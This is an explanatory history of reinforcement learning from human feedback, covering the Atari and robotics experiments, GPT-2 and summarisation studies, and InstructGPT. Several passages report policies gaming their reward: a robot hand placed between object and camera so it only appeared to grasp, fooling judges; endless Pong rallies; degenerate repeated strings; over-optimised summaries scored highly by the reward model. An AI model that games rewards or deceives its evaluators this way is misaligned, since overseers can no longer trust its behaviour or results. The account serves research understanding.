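On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match policies trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that this might be because the reward model also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to a reward, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task, however, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked better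 than simulated ones, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons each, human feedback usually did about as well as the same number of simulated comparisons or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer. The results varied widely between games:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to training on the true reward.
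- In Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on simulated comparisons improved substantially but never caught up.
- In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of this game are confusing to judge.
- In Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the true reward. A beginner that steers at random seldom overtakes a car and so seldom scores, but the labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

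In Enduro, the human-trained policy outperformed one particular learning algorithm trained on the game's score, but a different algorithm trained on the score did about as well as the human-trained policy. DeepMind's post on the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), describes the failures more bluntly, listing Qbert and Breakout as games where the system "failed to work at all".

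The researchers then tried behaviour for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which produced a working but less elegant backflip. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, a policy for Enduro learned to keep level with other cars for much of the game instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it.

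These demonstrations are the most direct evidence that people can use comparisons to teach something they have not written down as a formula. They are also the least rigorous part of the work, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, knew exactly how the system used it, and offered videos as evidence of success.

The experiments on the standard tasks also used few runs. The curves for simulated feedback average five runs in robotics and three in Atari, but those for human feedback show a single run per task. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so a small gap between human and simulated feedback on any one task may be luck. The overall finding that human feedback worked on most of about fifteen tasks is much more reliable than the result on any single task. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

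### Comparisons, clips and continued feedback

The team's experience matched Christiano's earlier argument against numerical scores. People found it much easier to be consistent when making comparisons than when giving scores, especially in the robotics tasks and the new behaviours, though the researchers didn't measure this.

The researchers tested whether comparisons lose useful information by training some reward models on the exact total reward of each clip instead of the simulated judge's comparisons. Exact scores contain more information, but comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. The scores in this experiment contained no human error, so it doesn't show how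 a person's inconsistent scores would have done.

Comparisons show which of two behaviors a judge prefers, but not by how much. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up study, points out that a judge who sees rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as one who sees 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to cover the rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the policies never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons did not show how much more it was worth to collect divers and bring them up than to shoot enemies.

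Clips worked far better than single frames. In the robotics tasks, a reward model trained on single frames would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips, their judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

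Picking clips on which the reward models disagreed helped less than expected, and on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the method.

The finding about when to collect feedback mattered most for later work. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally forever. Leike and colleagues attribute this to the weakness described in the previous section, that a reward model can overrate behaviour nobody has judged. If people keep giving feedback during training, they can mark down the strange behaviour, which corrects the reward model.

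Continued feedback helps only if people can see the problem. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people judging the clips, and more comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

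### The cost of human judgement

The method was designed to make human feedback practical. An Atari policy trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second, far too much for people to score by hand. The 5,500 pairs of clips contained 275,000 steps, about 0.5% of the total, and the reward model scored the rest.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a policy for one game took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out the researchers' own time and the work of managing labellers. By this estimate, labour and computing had come to cost similar amounts. Reducing the number of comparisons much further would have saved little money, which is why the researchers said they were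 already seeing diminishing returns.

### Adding demonstrations

The 2017 policies began by acting at random, so at first people could only compare clips of random behavior. This does not work in some games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must complete a long series of correct moves before anything good happens, so a judge has no reason to prefer one early clip over another. Each comparison also provides only about one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 comparisons an hour.

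Their solution was to start with demonstrations. An expert game tester played three to nine rounds of each of nine Atari games, and the policy first learned to imitate the tester. Training then continued with comparisons, as in 2017. In some versions, the software also made comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any clip of the early policy.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. The average scores below compare the combined method, with a simulated judge making the comparisons, to policies that had the same demonstrations and the true reward.

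| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
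| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the expert was poor at both and lost at Pong by eight points on average. In six of the other games, the policy remained well below the expert. Still, in at least two games, comparisons produced a policy much better than the expert, which imitation alone could not have done.

The study also qualifies the 2017 findings on human judges. People did better than the simulated judge in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse in three. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were mistakes, which did serious harm only in Montezuma's Revenge. Their attempts to be helpful were a bigger problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips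 in which the player hit the ball, so losing the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart gave an easy hit. The same tendency had helped in Enduro, where rewarding partial progress led towards the real goal.

Finally, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. The frozen models did not do significantly better in any game than reward models that were still learning alongside the policy, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind when feedback continued during training.

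### From games to text

These experiments showed that a few hours of ordinary people's judgements could train a deep neural network, at a price any laboratory could afford, but they did not show that the same would hold for language. A labeller can see in two seconds whether a ball went past a paddle, but has to read a summary, and perhaps the article too, to judge whether it is accurate. If each judgement took a minute, 5,000 of them would take 83 hours and cost about $600 at the same wage. That is still cheap, so the quality of the judgements was a more serious concern than their price. A fluent but false sentence could fool a reader much as the robot hand fooled people watching through one camera, and the white lines added to fix that problem would not help with text.

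Text also has no independent score for checking a reward model. In Atari, the researchers found that a reward model had gone wrong because the game score fell as the predicted reward rose. To check a summary or an answer, researchers can only ask more people, who may miss the same problems as the first group.

Language looked easier in one respect, because a base model can already write passable text, which gives labellers real alternatives to compare from the start. The Atari policies had to learn everything from scratch, and comparisons failed when an untrained policy never did anything worth preferring.

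## Experiments on text: style and summaries

OpenAI's first experiments with language used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained it with the procedure described earlier, in which labellers pick the best of four outputs. They took the KL penalty from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used one in 2017 on models trained with rules from music theory and in 2019 on dialogue models. OpenAI wrote in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that it aimed to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Two tasks were about the style of a passage and two were about summarising.

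### Changing the style of a passage

In the style tasks, the model read an excerpt from a book and wrote the next sentence or so. Labellers picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After training on about 5,000 of these choices per task, the model was tested on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers voting on each comparison. They preferred its continuations to those of the model before this training 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement, and training on fewer than 5,000 gave worse results.

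One excerpt ends as three characters walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. Before training, GPT-2 continued with the sort of questions people ask at a police station. After training, it had the constable smile at the visitors in all three of the paper's sample continuations. The labellers had asked for cheerful text, and this is a rather limited form of cheerfulness.

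Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without collecting human judgements of its text. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews to tell positive text from negative, and used its output as the reward. Labellers preferred the model trained on a few thousand human judgements to this one on 77% of excerpts, so the direct judgements were a better guide to what people wanted than the classifier was.

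The classifier also made it easy for the researchers to see what happens without the KL penalty. The policy learned to answer every excerpt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

In the style experiments, a policy whose labellers had seen only the starting model's outputs did as well as one whose labellers kept judging its latest outputs during training. In the games, by contrast, policies had gone wrong when people gave all their feedback at the start. The researchers suggested that early feedback was enough for style because the tasks needed so little data. Earlier work had shown that a model trained only to predict text can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

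### Summaries that copied the text

Summaries were harder. One task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and treated the sites' bullet-point highlights as human-written summaries. The other used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end long posts with a short version marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The main models trained on 60,000 four-way choices per task, and labellers judged the policy's latest outputs during training.

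The researchers then compared the trained model's summaries with several alternatives on 1,024 texts from each source. These are the shares of texts on which most of the three labellers preferred the trained model:

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 with no further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
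| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that labellers preferred the opening of the text to both the trained model's summaries and the human ones. So something was wrong with the result in the third row, which on its own would suggest that a fairly small language model had become far better than people at summarising.

The trained model copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries directly from the text, compared with 1% and 3% in the human summaries. Nothing in the model's design favoured copying, so the copying came from the training. The model began its summary with the first three words of the text 28% of the time on Reddit and 78% on news, but almost never when the text opened with a greeting or a label such as "Winner:". The researchers could not attribute this exception to the reward model, because GPT-2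 skipped such openings before any fine-tuning.

Labellers favoured copied summaries partly because copying is an easy way to be accurate. Their instructions told them to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but did not mention copying. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles from each model. The copying model was accurate on 26 of the posts and 29 of the articles, while the model that imitated human summaries was accurate on only 8 and 19. The imitating model wrote in its own words but often swapped names or merged separate facts.

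That doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human summaries, which the researchers judged to be accurate and better at conveying the main message. OpenAI concluded that labellers wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase means reading the whole text and thinking about it, while a glance is enough to confirm that a sentence appears in the text. The labellers rewarded what was quick to check. The method then worked as designed, with the reward model learning to predict their choices and the policy learning to write what the reward model scored highly.

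The agreement rates fit this account. On Reddit summaries, two labellers picked the same one of four options 46% of the time, a labeller and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. (The paper's text gives different figures for labellers and researchers, but its results table lists those figures under pairs of labellers.) The labellers probably shared a habit, since they agreed more with each other than with the researchers who set the task, although the samples were small enough for some of the gap to be chance.

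Stiennon and colleagues later found that the earlier labellers' preference for copied openings was more justified on news than it first seemed. New, carefully trained labellers also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to human summaries. The researchers then read the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest gaps in ratings. In 13 of them, the human summary left out a key point, usually because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that was not in the article. On Reddit posts, however, the new labellers rated copied openings poorly. The shortcut therefore best explains the Reddit results but only partly explains the news results.

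### Ratings in place of ROUGE

Before this work, researchers who trained summarisers with reinforcement learning usually based the reward on ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and short phrases from a human-written summary reappear in the model's summary. The copying model scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the model that imitated human summaries, but labellers preferred the copying model by a wide margin.

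A German and Israeli group was working on the same problem at the same time. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, which crowd workers had rated for quality. Most of the summaries with high ROUGE scores did not have high ratings. The group then trained a reward model on the ratings. It worked slightly better when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs made from the ratings than when trained to predict the ratings directly. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human judgement, compared with about 0.3 for ROUGE.

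Böhm and colleagues used this reward model to train a system that selects sentences from an article and then rephrases them. Three people compared its summaries of 20 articles with those of the same system trained on ROUGE. The version with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version on 15%. The test was small, and reinforcement learning affected only the choice of sentences, not the rephrasing. But the result is independent evidence that a reward learned from a modest number of human judgements can beat a standard formula. The group avoided the copying problem because selecting sentences was part of their system's design.

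### Live labelling and the sign-flip bug

Ziegler and colleagues blamed much of the trouble on live labelling, though it seemed to help with summaries, unlike style. On 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, the policy trained with live feedback beat one trained only on judgements of the original GPT-2's outputs. But the system needed answers from labellers within about half an hour. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, checked their work by mixing in questions with known answers. By the time a careless worker had failed enough of these to be caught, the system had often already trained on that person's choices. The researchers sometimes discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. Collecting more labels did not reliably improve the summaries. On Reddit, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

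An early version of the project asked labellers for marks out of ten, which also tested Christiano's argument against such marks. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy improved. The researchers noted that if many marks clustered on a few values, such as 7 and 8, labellers could fool the quality checks with a simple strategy.

The project's best-known mishap was a bug, introduced while reorganising the code, that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was rewarded more for the continuations that labellers liked least. This would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy continued to write natural English while optimising for the lowest possible ratings.

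The task was to write cheerful continuations, and labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, however cheerful it was. With the sign reversed, such text earned the highest reward, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that future systems should let labellers halt training, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

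The consequences were minor because the model was experimental and nobody outside the project was using it. The bug still showed that a reward model trained on human preferences also gives its lowest scores to the text people like least, so a single coding error can train the policy to produce that text instead. The KL penalty keeps the text sensible in either case.

### A second attempt at summaries

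In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues collected judgements in large batches between rounds of training, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. They also used larger models, built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening of a news article already gave a summary that left little to improve. They removed unsuitable posts and kept only those whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which left about 123,000. Roughly two-thirds of these were about relationships.

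The biggest change was in how the researchers worked with labellers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, so labellers earned nothing extra by hurrying. During paid training, new labellers saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards they could ask questions in a shared chat room, and they sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers dropped the worst performers.

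They also changed the task to make the old shortcut harder. Before seeing the post, labellers had to read each summary and write down what they took it to mean. This exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who had already read the post. Labellers then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, the researchers estimated that labellers agreed with them 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because there were now two options instead of four, and random choices would agree half the time. More importantly, labellers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true before.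 Stiennon and colleagues defined the goal as good summaries "according to our judgments" and hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves, so the agreement rate measures how well the labellers stood in for them.

The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and released them publicly. They first trained each model to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, then used the result as the starting policy for RLHF. They repeated the cycle several times, training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected by then.

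### Results on Reddit posts and news

The researchers tested each model by asking labellers to choose between its summary and the one the post's author had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, won 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback won about 70% of the time. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave 45% of its summaries full marks, compared with 23% of the human summaries and 20% of those from the same-sized model trained by imitation. The largest improvement was in the summaries' coverage of important information.

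Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies trained on their feedback learned to write nearly as much as the limit allowed. To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted which of two summaries would win, based on which policy wrote it and the ratio of their lengths. They then calculated the expected result for summaries of equal length. The win rate of the 6.7-billion-parameter model fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the same-sized model trained by imitation.

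Copying does not explain the rest. The researchers measured how much of each summary's wording followed the wording of the post. Among the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the overlap was 46% for the one trained with human feedback, 49% for the one trained by imitation, and 61% for the base model. Better labelling had removed copying as the main fault of the 2019 summaries, though it may not have been the only cause. The new models were also larger and had first been trained by imitation, which had greatly reduced copying in 2019 too.

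The models also did well on news articles, although their human feedback had all been about Reddit posts. On the seven-point scale, the 6.7-billion-parameter model averaged 5.25, compared with 4.41 for its counterpart trained to imitate Reddit summaries. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and the human summaries averaged 5.54, but both sets of summaries were nearly twice as long. This suggests that the reward model had learned something general about good summaries, not just what makes a good summary of a Reddit post. The first three sentences of each article scored higher than all of these, averaging 6.23.

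The same pool of labellers both trained and judged the models, so any preference they shared, such as the one for length, would count in the models' favour. Researchers checked some of the final judgements and agreed with the labellers 73% of the time, which makes it unlikely that a crude shortcut like the one in 2019 produced the result. The human summaries were also fairly easy to beat, since Reddit users had written them quickly and without pay. OpenAI said that its models had probably not reached human level.

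### What the reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. On summaries from the models trained by imitation, it matched an individual labeller's choice around 70% of the time, about as often as another labeller did. ROUGE matched labellers' choices less than 60% of the time on those summaries, and no better than chance on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback.

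Another test showed that the reward model favoured longer summaries even more than labellers did. Labellers edited some summaries to improve them, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which was which. When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the improved version 89% of the time, the same rate as people. When the edit made it shorter, the reward model preferred it only 66% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

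Some of the posts came from a section of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of these posts, the smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time, presumably because many of the other posts it learned from do ask for advice. The larger reward model usually preferred the original. In general, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

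### Measuring over-optimisation

These faults matter more the harder a policy is trained against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, weakening the KL penalty each time. Summarisation has no game score to show when a policy is exploiting the faults, so they had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. With penalty coefficients (β) of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended up 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from their starting point, respectively.

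The result was the first over-optimisation curve for text. With light training, labellers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With further training, the predicted preference kept rising while labellers' actual preference levelled off and then fell. The best summaries came from policies whose average reward-model score was about that of the top 1% of human summaries.

The policy at the far end of the curve had drifted 250 nats from the starting model. Over a 48-token summary, that is about 5 nats per token, so the policy gave a typical token it wrote well over 100 times the probability that the starting model gave it. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which drifted 14 nats, the figure was about 1.3 times. The over-optimised policy summarised a post from a 28-year-old man who wondered if he was too old to take up gymnastics. Its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly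 postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a lazy colleague and a dishonest roommate used nearly the same phrases. Each summary still gave the rough gist of its post, and the reward model scored them all very highly.

The formula for the best policy predicts this failure when the penalty is weak, because labellers had never compared summaries like these. The graph compares the reward model only with labellers, so if the labellers were wrong about something, both lines would rise together and the graph would show no problem. Later researchers studied over-optimisation in more detail and on larger models.

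The researchers also tried a method with no reinforcement learning, called best-of-N. The starting model writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the output a known distance from the starting model:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Picking the best of 64 summaries, for example, gives a divergence of about 3.2 nats. When a best-of-N policy and a PPO policy had the same average score, labellers rated their summaries about equally, although the PPO policy had drifted further. So for these summaries, the benefit came mostly from a good reward model, and PPO was one way of using it. Best-of-N needs no extra training but has to write N summaries every time, which would take a lot of computation in a product. The researchers also used best-of-N to compare rewards, and found that choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner,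 and at a much lower quality, than choosing by any of their reward models.

### The missing comparison with demonstrations

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. The models trained by imitation learned from what Reddit users had written, while the models trained with human feedback benefited from trained, well-supervised labellers. The difference between 43% and 61% therefore reflects both a different method and better data. A fair test would have required paying the same labellers to spend the same time writing good summaries, then training a model to imitate those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford it.

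Much of the same team ran such a test a year later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had the same trained labellers write summaries of book passages, which served as demonstrations, and compare summaries written by models. They then trained models with 6 billion parameters on different mixtures of demonstrations and comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

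Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as demonstrations. The mixture of 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons therefore took as much labour as about 13,300 demonstrations, yet it beat 20,000 demonstrations. This is the best evidence from these early projects that comparisons have an advantage beyond better labelling. It also suggests that comparisons help most once a model has seen enough demonstrations to write decent summaries, because further demonstrations then add little. The test covered only one kind of task and did not count the computing that reinforcement learning requires, only people's time.

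The project mainly aimed to find a way for people to judge work they could not easily check. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, and each judgement would have been over 50 times more expensive if labellers had read the whole book, so the researchers split each book into short passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, labellers wrote or compared summaries of a text short enough to read quickly.

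The largest model had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. The researchers tested it on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which it had not seen in training, and had two people read each book and rate the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. Training with human feedback produced clearly better summaries than imitation alone at 175 billion parameters, but the difference was smaller at 6 billion.

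Splitting the book also hid some errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand. The model reported a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. Labellers at the next level judged each new summary only against the summaries below it, so a new summary that repeated the false proposal would look accurate.

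## The test on customers' instructions: InstructGPT

OpenAI's customers asked for many kinds of text. When labellers sorted the customers' prompts by type, 46% asked for new text of some kind, 12% were general questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary. Ouyang and colleagues made up examples to illustrate the real requests, including a Facebook advertisement aimed at parents, rap lyrics about a news article, and a lighter version of a very formal text. Researchers who train a model only to summarise can tell labellers in detail what a good summary is, but no short list of criteria covers all of these tasks. InstructGPT therefore tested whether one reward model could learn to score answers to almost any request.

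### The labellers and the prompts

The researchers used a screening test to choose about 40 labellers. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several answers to the same prompt, and wrote answers to prompts that needed tact. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average mark of about 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive text.

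Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Most thought the pay was fair, but Ouyang and colleagues confirm in the NeurIPS version of the paper that they did not disclose the hourly wage or the total paid. The News International later reported that OpenAI's contractors earned from $15 an hour, without benefits. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* attributes that figure to NBC News. The figure dates from after ChatGPT's release and may not apply to InstructGPT, although one of those contractors, Alexej Savreux, worked on both.

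The researchers built three sets of training prompts:

| Purpose | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations for SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Practice for PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The customers' prompts came from the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where OpenAI notified people that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from each customer. They also kept prompts from customers in the test set out of the training set, so that the models could not do well just because they had been trained on the same customers' requests.

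There were fewer distinct instructions than demonstrations, because labellers often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made several training prompts from it by changing which examples appeared. Most demonstrations were short. They averaged 38 tokens for the labellers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

### From rankings to a trained policy

For the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. With K answers, each can be paired with K − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice, so the number of comparisons is:

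pairs = K(K − 1)/2

Four answers give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped.

The pairs from one prompt overlap a great deal. A labeller who ranks nine answers from best to worst makes eight judgements between neighbours, and the other 28 pairs follow from those. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer could appear in up to eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training answers too closely and predicting new choices badly. The researchers then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update and averaged their losses, which solved the problem. This also took much less computation, because the network had to process each answer only once.

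The researchers trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, but used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models and some from PPO policies, so the project relied less on repeated rounds of feedback than the 2020 work on summaries had.

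During PPO, each policy wrote about 256,000 answers to the 31,144 prompts, or about eight per prompt. The full objective was:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first average is the penalised reward described earlier, taken over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second, which is new, is taken over passages z from GPT-3's original training text and rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They call models trained without the second term "PPO" and those trained with it "PPO-ptx". The name InstructGPT normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

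Labellers' ratings were best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02. They were poor with no KL penalty, and also at β = 2, where the penalty prevented most of the improvement.

### What labellers preferred

The main test used prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85 ± 3% of the time.

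GPT-3 did better when the researchers placed a few-shot prefix, a fixed passage meant to get it to follow instructions, before every instruction. To find a good prefix, two of the researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest in which each spent an hour trying out options. Almeida's won because it led GPT-3 to the highest reward-model score. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this prefix 71% of the time, give or take 4 points. InstructGPT therefore beat GPT-3 with a good general-purpose prompt, but a customer who spent days refining a prompt for one task might have got more out of GPT-3.

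The best-known result is that labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. The main graph supports this indirectly, by comparing each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The smaller InstructGPT was preferred to the SFT model more often than GPT-3 was.

The small InstructGPT still knew less than the large GPT-3. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%. But a labeller who has asked for a short story will prefer a mediocre story to a well-written list of other story assignments. The labellers' preference for the small model shows how much of GPT-3's ability was wasted on customers' prompts.

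Labellers also answered yes-or-no questions about each response. With results from all model sizes combined, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task, obey explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less", and use language suitable for a customer assistant.

### How much each step added

The same graph shows the effect of each stage of training. GPT-3 alone did worst. Adding the few-shot prefix gave a clear improvement, SFT gave another, and PPO gave a third. Mixing in the original training text made little difference to labellers' preferences.

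The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. This figure is the study's best measure of the effect of comparisons and reinforcement learning, because both models started from the same base model and learned from the labellers' demonstrations. The SFT model was also a strong baseline. The researchers trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations, well past the point where the usual measure of error began to worsen, because the extra passes improved labellers' ratings. They then chose the version with the highest reward model score.

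But InstructGPT had learned from far more prompts like those in the test than the model trained on demonstrations alone. Only 1,430 of the demonstrations answered customers' prompts, while the reward model was trained on rankings of answers to 26,584 such prompts and PPO used 31,144. Ouyang and colleagues did not test what would have happened if labellers had spent their ranking time writing demonstrations for customers' prompts. As with the 2020 summaries, the win rate reflects differences in both method and data.

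In Arize's interview *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Lowe said the team used both demonstrations and comparisons because demonstrations can change a model's behaviour drastically, while comparisons allow finer adjustments. If a model is bad at summarising, Lowe said, ranking its bad summaries is not very useful, and it is better to show it some good ones first. Long Ouyang added that demonstrations are not strictly necessary, and that the team sometimes skipped them when a few-shot prompt already produced acceptable answers.

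### Models trained on public datasets

Other researchers had already trained models to follow instructions without hiring people to write or rank answers. They took public datasets for tasks such as translation and classification, added a written instruction to each example, and trained models on the results. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two well-known collections of this kind, FLAN and T0.

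Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. Labellers rated both about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix. So about 13,000 demonstrations produced a better assistant for these customers than a million examples from public datasets. Training the FLAN model further would probably not have helped, since its reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

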